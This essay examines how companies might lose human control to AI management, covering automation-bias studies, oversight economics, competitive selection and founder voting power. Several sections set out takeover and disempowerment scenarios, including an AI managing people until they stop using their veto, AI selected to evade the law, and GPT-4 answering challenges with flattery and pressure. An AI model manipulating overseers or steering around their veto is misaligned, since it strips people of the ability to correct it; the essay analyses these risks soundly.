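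Expertise helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but not always enough. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers normally gave the correct rating about 80% of the time, but only about 20% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Even very experienced readers dropped from 82% to less than 46%.

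Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and four without. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who worked through many tasks quickly and had no stake in the outcome. The four studies without such evidence all tested experts on tasks that suited them, and evidence of the bias was much weaker in studies that gave experts a realistic version of their own work. Directors are experienced and have a stake in the result, so they may do better than the crowd workers. But the survey also notes that the bias can be worse when people make predictions, and most strategic decisions depend on a forecast.

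People can also err by trusting AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. This distrust may not keep people in control, because a company that tracks its results will notice if its managers keep overruling good advice, and may take away their veto.

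### Why explanations and better AI may not help

Requiring an AI to explain its recommendations may not help people keep control of decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 early-stage innovations. Some had no AI, some saw only its recommendation, and some also saw a written rationale. Both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone, which is why companies will want to use it. But evaluators who saw the rationales, apparently persuaded by a coherent story, were more likely to comply with the AI, and their decisions were no better than those of evaluators who saw only its recommendation. There were also signs that the rationales led people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

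People with money at stake may not want an AI's decisions explained. In the experiment behind *Preference for Explainable AI*, people acted as loan officers and could consult an AI's predictions of who would default on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. The explanations could reveal that the AI penalised applicants who were female or not white, and people who saw this were more likely to overrule it. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions but avoided the explanations more often, by 8.8 percentage points according to Altiorem's summary of the research. The effect faded when the explanations left out applicants' demographics, so these participants were apparently avoiding knowledge of the bias more than the extra reading. Managers whose pay depends on profit have a similar reason not to ask how an AI produces that profit.

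Questioning the AI directly may not work either. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they challenged its answer, the model kept the same conclusion and produced more statistics to support it, followed by apologies, flattery and reassurance. GPT-4 is several generations old and current models may respond differently, but asking an adviser to assess its own advice is still not a strong check.

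The problem does not necessarily fade as AI makes fewer mistakes. Dell'Acqua argued in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a more accurate AI gives people less reason to make an effort, and tested the idea on recruiters. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve over time, while those with the worse AI stayed alert and got better at using it.

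Companies could pay reviewers to stay alert, but the pay needed for consistent vigilance rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Suppose that a proper check takes $100 worth of effort and always finds a mistake if there is one, and that the reviewer is rewarded only for finding one. To make checking worthwhile, the reward must be at least $1,000 if one decision in ten is wrong, and at least $100,000 if one in a thousand is. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) states the general result that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

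Even well-paid reviewers have limited time, and inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare faults. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, the agency approves 50% more harmful applications than before, even though each review is more accurate. The same calculation would apply to a board whose AI brings it three times as many proposals.

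None of these experiments tested real boards deciding company strategy. Directors, unlike the participants, can commission an independent report or take a month to think. Still, the studies suggest that a signature alone is poor evidence that somebody understood the decision.

### The cost of taking a decision back

A board that has approved too much can still change its mind, but only at a loss. Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who lets a subordinate start a project without permission but can stop it later at some loss to herself. She will stop it only if letting it continue would be worse for her, so the subordinate in effect decides everything that matters less to her than that loss. If AI runs much of a company, the loss from intervening is likely to grow every year.

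When people hand work over to AI, they can lose the skill to do it themselves. Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) on doctors who used AI in endoscopy and became worse at making diagnoses without it. A programmer whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed likewise felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty". Retraining can fix this while the company still employs its experienced people. Once it has dismissed them, it has to find replacements, and there may be few. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "missing junior loop", in which AI does the work beginners used to learn from, so fewer people become able to check it. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *When we cannot keep up with verification* reports that employment among younger workers in occupations exposed to AI has already fallen by around 16%. AI may not be the only cause, but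 a company that wanted human managers again in ten years would need today's juniors.

The new managers would also have to understand what they were taking over. An AI that manages suppliers might make thousands of contracts with other companies' AI systems, each sensible given the others, and leave no summary that a person could follow. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch AI agents' errors by reviewing their outputs, and so have to supervise the agents as they work. A company that looked only at results would know that the contracts were profitable but not how to manage them.

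The largest cost of taking decisions back from AI may be the profit lost while people relearn the work. Suppose a robot maker earns $1 billion a year under AI management. Its directors expect that returning to human managers would reduce profits by $300 million a year for two years and add $200 million in recruitment costs, for a total of $800 million. If the AI's choices cost shareholders $50 million a year compared with the choices they would have wanted, the change would take 16 years to pay for itself, even ignoring interest. A board that cared only about shareholders' returns might reasonably leave the AI in charge, especially if rivals could use those two years to take the company's customers.

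The board could, however, replace the AI system with another one rather than bring people back. This might be quick if the new system could read the old one's records. Competition between AI suppliers would then give the board some of the leverage it now gets from having other candidates for chief executive. A company that makes its own AI would find switching harder, because it would have to fall back on an older version of the same system or buy from a competitor.

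### AI as the owners' tool

The discussion so far has treated the AI as a subordinate whose aims may differ from its superior's. Shareholders already have this problem with human managers, and AI could help them with it. A manager can hide bad news, favour a friend's firm or drop an instruction that would shrink his department. An AI could check every invoice against the contracts and report discrepancies to the board. It could also carry out such instructions itself, so owners would no longer have to rely on a manager's loyalty.

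*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) reverses Aghion and Tirole's model to examine this case. The AI looks for whatever is best for the owner, while the human has other aims. A lorry driver might plan his route around lunch in a friend's town, for example, or a hiring manager might discriminate. The owner has to choose which of them gets the final say, and sometimes the choice is easy. If a manager deciding alone would deliver 70% of the most the owner could gain, an AI that finds the owner's best option at least 70% of the time should decide instead.

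If the AI is less reliable than that, giving it the final say can lose useful information, because the human then has less reason to find out things the AI doesn't know. Athey and colleagues show that an owner might therefore leave the decision with the human, or even choose a less reliable AI than the best available so that the human keeps making an effort. This gives a company a purely commercial reason to keep people involved, but the reason weakens as AI improves. In the model, an owner who could have a perfect AI would use it and give it the decision.

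Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering why owners delegate. They give managers discretion because they can't foresee everything. A manager ordered to buy steel at a fixed price couldn't take advantage of a fall in the market, and one ordered to buy at the lowest price would have to ignore the steel's quality and the supplier's labour troubles. But when the relevant facts are computable, owners can work out the best decision themselves or have a machine do it continuously, under rules in the company's charter, its bylaws or a contract. They then gain much less from delegating to managers, and a manager comes to resemble a trustee, who protects property more than he exercises business judgement. Fagan accepts that machines still can't compute everything a company does, because some changes are unforeseeable, and says this is why no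 corporation has eliminated managers' discretion.

AI could also make it easier for directors to check AI. In the earlier example, a tool that halved the effort of the director's own investigations would double her chance of working out the answer, and the well-aligned AI's share of decisions would drop from 81% to 67%. The Boston Consulting Group study recommends something similar, a separate "judge" system to criticise the first system's output. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that this can create false confidence. If both systems tend to fail in the same way, mistakes will get past both while measured oversight looks healthy.

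Part of Fagan's argument is less comfortable for owners. He suggests that once an algorithm outperforms human specialists, directors may need to do little more than make sure it still does, perhaps by keeping the software up to date. An accountant can rely on a pocket calculator without redoing its sums by hand because each sum has one right answer, which anyone can check, and the calculator has no influence over which sums the accountant does. But a system that proposes a company's strategy affects what the company is trying to achieve, and directors could confirm that it was more capable than they were without learning whether it was pursuing their aims.

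### When owners gain and when they lose

Owners have most to gain from AI where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct. Aghion and Tirole contrast their own model with models of monitoring, in which a manager might embezzle money or a taxpayer might cheat, and in which closer checking always improves behaviour. AI makes such checking easier, so it should help owners prevent theft, self-dealing and disobedience. It helps them much less in choosing between several honest plans, because no rule determines which is best and they depend on whoever has studied the question. The shareholders of a heavily automated company might be able to trace every expense claim but not know whether the company needs a second factory.

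Whether owners keep control also depends largely on how completely they can state what they want. "Never pay a supplier more than the published price" leaves an AI little to interpret, while "Maximise long-term profit" leaves it nearly everything. Fagan's computable decisions mostly follow precise instructions like the first, but the decisions that determine a company's direction mostly follow open-ended ones like the second. When an AI makes those open-ended decisions, owners are safe only if its aims match theirs or they can discover a mismatch in time.

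The gains go to whoever gives the AI its instructions. That may be a founder with most of the votes, but it is unlikely to be the small shareholders. If the chief executive gives the instructions, small shareholders could even end up worse off, because she would no longer depend on subordinates who might have warned the board about her.

These gains can also fade. A founder who replaces her managers with an obedient AI has more control at first. If she then stops following the details, and the people who could have explained them find other work, she will come to rely on the AI as shareholders have long relied on managers. She would keep all her votes, but overruling the AI would get harder each year.

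## Whether competition forces companies to automate their management

A founder who notices that she is coming to depend on an AI could slow down, keep more of her managers and accept lower profits. Several writers on AI doubt that she would have this choice for long, because her rivals might not slow down with her. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes able to manage companies more cheaply, faster or better than people can.
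2. Customers and investors reward the companies that let it.
3. Companies that keep people involved in their decisions shrink, sell themselves to automated rivals or copy them.
4. Control of companies therefore passes to AI, although no owner wanted that.

Even if competition forces a company to let AI manage everything, the company could still employ a few people able to change the AI's aims or replace it. Control would pass to AI only if keeping that ability also put companies at a disadvantage, perhaps because they lose orders while they wait for their boards to decide, or because people who understand the business are expensive.

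### Selection without intent

Competition can change how companies behave without changing anyone's mind. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that businesspeople can't maximise profits because they can't foresee the results of their decisions, but that companies that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road would still be driving, and they would appear to have planned ahead.

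One of his examples comes close to automation. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells a survey that he doesn't adjust his workforce to wages. Companies that happen to use less labour relative to capital will still have lower costs and a better chance of surviving. The average company will come to use less labour, even if no manager ever replaces a worker with a machine. In the same way, the average company could come to have fewer human managers without any board deciding to dismiss them, as long as companies differed in this at the start.

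Managers also act deliberately, and Alchian thought that when they can't tell what works, they copy whatever successful companies have in common. Imitation then plays the role of heredity in biology, innovation that of mutation, and profit that of natural selection. Copying is also safer for the manager, because a new idea that fails looks inexcusable. An executive might therefore automate her planning department because the market leader did, without knowing whether automation is why that company leads.

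A few automated companies with spectacular records would prove little unless we knew how many others had tried the same thing and failed, because the successful ones might just have been lucky. Alchian shows how long luck can last with a calculation from the mathematician Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the scores are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and one player in each would have led the whole time by chance.

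Alchian's theory also leaves more room for human managers than the four-step argument does. A company only has to do better than its actual rivals, so if every robot maker kept people in charge, none would be at a disadvantage, although one that automated its management could end the arrangement. Companies can also get stuck, like the nearsighted grasshopper Alchian describes, which climbs to the top of one rock but can't reach the top of the pile because it would have to climb down first. If a half-automated company does worse than either a human-run or a fully automated one, perhaps because its people and software keep waiting for each other, then cautious companies that try half measures will go back to human managers.

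### A web of automated companies

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines where such pressure could lead. Software firms sell a "management assistant" that studies a company's cash flow, communications and personal relations, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can supervise their staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies close deals faster and begin to trade mainly with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Each company in the web tries, roughly speaking, to maximise production, but its real aims are encoded in opaque software that developers tuned on whatever was profitable in the early days.

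People benefit from this for a long time. Goods become so cheap that nobody can persuade a court that consumers have suffered, and worried board members can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend too heavily on the factories to stop the companies, which go on to use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. Scott Alexander had doubted that a closed loop of steel and mining robots could arise, because nobody would pay for one. This objection largely doesn't apply to Critch's web, because it sells to people until late in the story.

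Critch retells the story with engineers automating their work before managers do, and again with banks that automate in time to keep up, but the ending stays the same. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even though different people lead at different moments and some wander off, because they soon rejoin. It can even be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one person out of it. If competition works like this, a single cautious founder or a single company with well-behaved AI changes very little. The stories show how the steps could fit together, but give no reason to think any particular step is likely. They also require boards and governments to go years without acting while they still can, and Critch mostly assumes this will happen.

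### Selection among AI systems

Unlike Alchian, who asked which companies survive, Hendrycks (2023) asks in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* which AI systems do. Natural selection works on any population whose members vary, pass on their features and differ in how well they spread, and he expects AI systems to meet these conditions. He predicts that people will check an AI manager's work carefully at first. After months or years with nothing to correct, he expects companies to drop the checks to save money, set the AI vaguer tasks, and then give it access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

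Competition may spread AI systems that owners would not have chosen. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. The second system will sometimes earn more, and when it does, the companies using it will grow and others will copy them. Hendrycks concludes that the most successful systems will tend to be selfish, meaning they will pursue their own interests with little regard for people. An honest developer doesn't solve the problem, because its product has to compete with everyone else's.

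Competition can select among AI managers only if they differ, and they may not differ much. If a handful of developers supply the models that manage most companies, those developers choose what the next version will be like, much as breeders do with dogs, which mostly do what people want. Developers want their models to sell, however, so competition would still influence their choices. An AI that breaks the law gives its company an advantage only if regulators rarely catch it or the fines are smaller than the gains, and a government could change both.

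### Why it might be hard to stop

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument beyond companies. Like L Rudolf L, Kulveit and colleagues expect states to neglect people they no longer need, and they expect the same of economies and cultures. In the summary of the paper's conference version, *Position*, they attribute people's loss of influence to "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions", and say that no AI needs to seek power for this to happen. Losses in one area then cause losses in another. A state that collects little tax from workers has less reason to listen when they ask it to restrain the companies that replaced them. Shareholders who lost control of a company would therefore be seeking help from courts and governments over which people had also lost influence.

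Companies that automate their management might also be unable to go back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that once AI-managed companies set the pace, others need more AI to keep up. They say people would then lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off would cut off what everybody lives on. They expect replacing human managers to seem inevitable, "not because anyone consciously aims to surrender authority", but because refusing would bring an immediate economic disadvantage. The argument depends on the size of that disadvantage, which they don't estimate.

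In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) imagines a chief executive whose rivals use AI aides to make faster and better decisions. She gets one too, and its advice is repeatedly good, until her job is just to click "yes, go ahead". He then asks whether she could keep up if everyone else in the company worked at a hundred times her speed. At that speed, the company would do 25 years of work at a human pace between quarterly board meetings.

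No robot factory could run at that speed. Concrete takes weeks to harden, suppliers take months to deliver, and new machines need testing. A robot maker's board might therefore keep up with its most important decisions, such as where to build, but not with pricing and purchasing. A company that sells only software has fewer such delays, so its board might find it harder to keep up.

### How long owners would have

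Much depends on the size of the advantage. For example, suppose automated companies start with 1% of a market and all other companies grow by 5% a year.

| Yearly growth of automated companies | Years until they have 10% of the market | Years until they have half |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 253 | 485 |
| 15% | 26 | 51 |
| 50% | 7 | 13 |

With an advantage of one percentage point, automated companies need almost five centuries to reach half the market, and the rest of the economy would hardly stay the same for that long. At 15% a year they need about 50 years, which gives legislators ample time to react. At 50% they need 13 years, only a little longer than some large companies take to plan and build a factory complex and recover its cost. In all three cases, more than half the time passes before automated companies have even a tenth of the market, so people who wait for clear evidence may use up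 most of the time they had to respond.

The table leaves out companies that switch to AI management later, although Alchian expected companies to copy one another. In the middle case, if 2% of the remaining human-run business also switches each year, automated companies reach half the market in about 16 years instead of 51. Even this modest rate of imitation has a larger effect than the early adopters' entire growth advantage, so surveys of what boards are planning may give better warning than market shares.

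The calculation also assumes that the advantage lasts. Rivals can usually buy the same software, and growth rates would then converge, but only because the rivals had automated their management too. The advantage could disappear more harmlessly if the early gains came from tasks that were easy to automate and the remaining tasks proved harder. Growth of 50 per cent a year is also a lot for an entire group of companies to sustain, since the whole market would have to nearly quadruple in 13 years. If the market couldn't grow that fast, automated companies would have to take existing customers from their rivals, who might cut prices or ask politicians for protection.

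### Whether AI managers would do better

An AI manager is worth using only if it does better than people after its mistakes are counted, but serious mistakes may be too rare for companies to judge this correctly. Suppose an AI manager saves a company $50 million a year but has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million a year, twice the saving, so a well-informed board would turn it down. Yet about 82% of the companies that used it would get through ten years without a disaster. They would report higher profits than their cautious rivals, attract investors and be copied by other companies.

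Costly errors by AI managers are therefore only a limited protection against automation. They would slow it if they came early and often, because boards would notice them and insurers would charge more to cover them. If they were rare and severe, competition could favour AI management for a decade, even where its eventual losses outweighed its gains. Owners would then lose control without getting better management in return.

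AI might also do much better at some parts of management than at others. Software is well suited to setting prices a thousand times a day, and a company that leaves this to people will probably lose money. But a company decides whether to enter a new industry only once every several years, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether another choice would have made more money. Competition puts little pressure on companies to automate decisions like these, which are also the ones that most affect a company's aims. Executives may still hand them over to AI, either to copy other companies or because they are used to taking its advice on everything else.

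### Why badly managed companies survive

Competition does not quickly remove badly managed companies. The economists Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, scored 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on how they set targets, tracked performance and rewarded staff. Companies with better scores tended to have higher productivity, profits and survival rates, but every country still had a long tail of very badly managed companies in business. Syverson (2011), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top in productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom.

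Companies don't always adopt better management, even when it would clearly be profitable. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom and colleagues describe an experiment that gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. It seems the owners hadn't adopted the recommended practices earlier mainly because they hadn't heard of them or didn't believe they would help. If companies can survive for decades with gaps like these in their management, they might also survive while keeping human managers at some cost.

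There are reasons to expect AI management to spread faster than good human management has. A company can't buy its competitors' habits, but it can buy the same software, and the supplier has a strong incentive to tell every owner about the software. Bloom and Van Reenen also found poor management more often where competition was weak, and in family firms that passed control to the eldest son. Companies therefore have the most room to be managed poorly in protected markets and where owners can't or won't replace the people in charge. The evidence suggests that human managers are less secure where companies compete hard for customers.

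The few companies that develop leading AI models may compete harder than a hundred small firms would if each expects most customers to go to whichever company first reaches some level of ability. Development takes so much capital that these companies are largely protected from newcomers, and they could in principle agree not to compete too hard with each other. But the pressure on each company depends less on the number of competitors than on what it stands to lose by coming second.

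### Who would want people to stay

Executives decide what a company automates, and few will volunteer to automate their own jobs. A chief executive can approve AI for purchasing and hiring while insisting that strategy needs human judgement. This is what Jensen and Meckling call an agency cost, but here it would help to keep people in charge. It mostly protects jobs at the top of the company. A chief executive has much less reason to protect the middle managers on whom boards rely for information.

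Shareholders may not put up with an executive who resists automating management. A company that would be worth far more under AI management would be an obvious takeover target. Executives who hold a lot of shares might not need pressure to automate. Someone with $200 million in stock gains more from a 20% rise in its price than from several more years of a $5 million salary.

Customers and regulators may want a person who answers for what a company does. A hospital buying surgical robots, for instance, will want to know who is responsible if one fails, and may pay extra for a supplier whose engineers approve each change. Critch cites research showing that companies have sometimes competed to raise safety standards and sometimes to cut them, depending on the industry. Human management could likewise become a selling point.

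A hospital or regulator usually needs somebody to sue, question or fire, and a company can supply that person without letting them decide anything. A director who signs whatever the AI recommends meets this need for the cost of one salary. Competition would tend to reduce human involvement to this minimum unless customers could tell whether the director was really checking the AI's recommendations, and even a long safety report might not show them that.

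### Whether a few people would keep control

Much of the published criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that competition will push people out of most decisions, but denies that everyone will lose control. The researcher Tom Davidson sets out this view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Like Trammell and Patel, he expects AI systems to remain people's property, and he doesn't think competition would change this. An owner can compete fully by letting her AI make as much money as possible for her, without overseeing it. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the states that matter most. If their AI systems are truthful, they will warn these people that they are about to lose power, and a group that small should be able to agree on how to prevent it.

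Davidson guesses that if researchers learn to make AI reliably do what its users want, it is about a tenth as likely that all humans will lose control as that there will be either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is a rough estimate from notes he wrote over a couple of days. He also objects to treating every decision handed to AI as a loss, because people are often selfish and mistaken, and a trustworthy AI might carry out their wishes better than they could.

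An owner who lets an AI make money without oversight keeps the income, but she keeps control only if she would learn of any reason to change her mind and the AI would obey her when she did. Davidson's argument depends on reliable alignment to meet both conditions. He agrees that without it, competition would push companies towards AI that can't be trusted. He also presents the most convincing opposing case he can, a scenario in which about twenty leading developers make AI models and hundreds of firms adapt them. Customers come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. People who object start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. He found this case more persuasive than he had expected.

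Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* reply that AI systems will serve institutions rather than the people who nominally run them. A company's AI might put the company's growth ahead of its chief executive's wishes, much as a good finance department does today. Whether the chief executive would lose control depends on who can change the AI's instructions. Critics fairly point out that powerful people would notice and try to change them, but they might still fail if each feared that the others would not hold back.

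Much of this dispute depends on whether keeping people in control is a one-time or a yearly expense for a company. Suppose two equally large companies compete, and one makes sure that its owners can always overrule its AI. If this shrinks the company by a tenth once, its share of their combined business falls from 50% to 47% and stays there. If it instead slows the company's growth from 15% to 14% a year while its competitor keeps growing at 15%, its share falls to 39% after 50 years. If its growth slows to 10% a year, its share falls to about 10% over the same period. Designing an AI that accepts correction might be mostly a one-time expense, but people who understand the business well enough to correct the AI have to be paid every year, and the studies of human oversight suggest that this expense may rise as AI improves.

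Some legal scholars doubt that stopping AI-run companies would help. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form for such companies and considers the objection that it would speed up the loss of human power. The paper replies that the returns from automating human work will go somewhere with or without these companies, and that taxes might discourage work by AI less than work by people, who can choose leisure instead. This reply addresses who gets the money, and the paper looks to political solutions for other kinds of disempowerment.

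Slowing competition might not be enough to keep people in control either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI could leave people without real control even if it had no rivals and no harmful final goal. If people can overrule the AI, their veto can get in the way of its goal, even if that goal is their own welfare, so it has a reason to manage them until they no longer use the veto. A monopoly could end up with the same rubber-stamping board as a company in a fiercely competitive market. The argument is theoretical, and it applies only to an AI that plans this far ahead and sees people's objections as an obstacle.

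### AI makers that need outside money

The pressure that competition puts on an AI maker depends partly on where its money comes from. In Alchian's account, a company survives by making profits, but OpenAI is not yet profitable. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). At that rate it would lose nearly $44 billion in a year, most of which would have to come from cash in hand, lenders or investors.

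OpenAI doesn't have to make a profit yet because investors fund it, so it could afford human managers that a struggling carmaker could not. But those investors expect rapid growth, and the company has to convince them again each time it needs more money. It would struggle to justify growing more slowly than a rival so that people could understand every decision. Investors could instead ask for more human oversight if they feared a disaster that would wipe out their stake, and they are more likely to do so after another company has had one.

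A fast-growing AI company would have a reason to take people out of its decisions even if doing so saved nothing on salaries, because delay costs it much more. If its revenue triples every year, being one month behind means having about 9% less revenue at any given time. By comparison, a thousand managers who cost $1 million each would account for little more than 1% of what OpenAI spends in a year.

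The largest technology companies earn enough from advertising, online shopping and cloud computing to survive an AI project that fails or falls behind. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Amazon's figure is about five times OpenAI's annualized third-quarter loss. Managers at these companies could decide to keep people in charge even if that slowed growth, and no lender could quickly force them to reconsider.

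That freedom is shrinking as they spend more. According to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their operations bring in. They can cover the gap for some time from savings or by borrowing on good terms. If it lasts for years, they will also have to persuade lenders and investors that they are growing as fast as their rivals.

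## Founder control at companies that make robots and AI

Lenders and investors can refuse to give a company more money, but at several of the largest AI companies they cannot outvote the founder. Mark Zuckerberg could keep people in every management job at Meta even if that halved the company's profit, or he could replace all those managers with AI. In either case, the other shareholders could do little except complain or sell their shares.

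### How a tenth of the shares can outvote the rest

Founders usually get control through multi-class shares. The company issues two kinds of share that earn the same dividend. The founder keeps the kind with extra votes, typically 10 or even 20 per share according to Fortune (2026), and the public buys the kind with one vote per share.

Suppose the founder owns a fraction b of all the shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. The founder's share of the votes is then

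10b / (10b + 1 − b).

If a founder owns a fraction b of a company's shares, and those shares carry 10 votes each while all others carry one, the founder has a majority of the votes when 10b is greater than 1 − b. That requires just over 1/11 of the shares, or about 9.1%. If the founder's shares carry 20 votes each, it requires just over 1/21, or about 4.8%.

A share normally loses its extra votes when the founder sells it, but a founder can sell many shares and still keep control. If her shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, a founder with 30% of the shares has 81% of the votes. After selling two thirds of her shares, she still has 53% of the votes but bears only 10% of the company's losses.

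### Who can outvote whom

The table shows how much this varies among companies that make AI, robots or the chips they run on.

| Company | Who | Share of votes | What they can decide without other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | about 61% (May 2026) | Who sits on the board |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | about 52% together (2026) | Who sits on the board, if they agree |
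| SpaceX | Elon Musk | about 82% (June 2026) | Who sits on the board, and whether he stays in charge |
| Tesla | Elon Musk | about 20% (December 2026) | Nothing that needs a shareholder vote |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | under 4% | Nothing that needs a shareholder vote |

Zuckerberg holds 61% of the votes at Meta with only about 13% of the economic interest, according to the British pension fund Railpen's *Pre-Declaration* (2026). About 1.76 billion ordinary shares and 342 million ten-vote shares were represented at the company's annual meeting in May, according to Meta (2026). A proposal backed by every ordinary share and opposed by every ten-vote share would have lost with 34% of the votes. Shareholders rejected the proposals from outside investors at that meeting, where Zuckerberg also set out his plans for AI agents and hardware, Barchart reports.

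The combined result can hide what other investors think. A proposal that won 30% of the votes at the meeting despite Zuckerberg's opposition would have had the support of 88% of the ordinary shares. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* is a shareholder proposal, collected by an investor network, for the company to publish the results for each class separately. This would not change who wins, but it would show a founder when almost all other investors disagreed with him.

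Google's founders, Page and Brin, together control 52% of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, though neither has a majority alone, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. They have left Sundar Pichai to run the company, but together they could replace the board that employs him. Large investors' share of the votes is much smaller than their share of the company. The asset manager BlackRock's 6.1% stake in Alphabet is worth roughly $130 billion but carries only 2.5% of the votes, according to the management scholar Jerry Davis in *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?* (2026).

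Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI companies depend on, has a single class of shares, each with one vote. Jensen Huang co-founded the company in 1993 and has run it ever since, but the other shareholders could remove him if they stopped thinking he was good at his job. A founder can lead a company for decades without extra votes, but perhaps only if he never asks investors to accept much lower profits than they could get from somebody else.

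### Why nobody can dismiss Musk from SpaceX

SpaceX makes rockets and satellites, and since February 2026 it has also owned the AI developer xAI. Holders of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five of the current eight. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed just before the company went public in June, Elon Musk would own 91.6% of the Class B shares, enough to choose those five. His 82% of the combined vote lets him choose the other three directors as well.

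At most companies with unequal votes, the board can formally dismiss the chief executive, as Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* points out. The founder might then replace the board, but the directors would have forced an open dispute. SpaceX's board cannot dismiss Musk, because under the company's charter only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as chief executive or chairman, or from the board. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), overseers of investment funds objected that "as a mathematical matter" he can be fired only if he votes against himself. The company also limits some legal claims by shareholders and sends disputes to arbitration, according to the journalist Echo Wang, so lawsuits are a weaker check too.

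Musk can already vote about 1.3 billion Class B shares that he hasn't yet earned, and they carry about a fifth of the votes in SpaceX. The shares are performance awards. He receives a billion of them in full only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values, up to $7.5 trillion, and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend on similar market values and on enormous data centres in space.

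Based on the filing's figures, Musk could sell every SpaceX share he has already earned and still choose most of the board with his unearned shares, because everyone else together owns only about 477 million Class B shares. Even then, nobody could dismiss him, though he would probably lose the unearned shares if he chose to leave the company.

Davis reports that almost half of the technology companies that have gone public since 2020 give some shares more votes than others, and he feared that other AI companies would follow SpaceX's example. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its founders did keep a majority of the votes on most matters, through a single special share.

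### Musk's demand for a quarter of Tesla

Tesla makes electric cars and is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. It has one vote per share, so Musk has had to ask the other shareholders for more control. In January 2024, when he had about 13% of the votes, he wrote on X, his social network, that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25%. He said he would prefer to build such products outside Tesla unless he had enough votes to be influential, but "not so much that I can't be overturned". He said he would have accepted multi-class shares, but had been told that Tesla couldn't introduce them after going public.

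On a call with investors in October 2025, Elon Musk asked whether Tesla's shareholders could oust him after he had built an "enormous robot army". He said he wasn't comfortable building one without at least a strong influence over the company. He presented this as a safety concern, since a shareholder majority he distrusted might otherwise control the robots. It was also a threat, because much of Tesla's share price depended on products he might build elsewhere.

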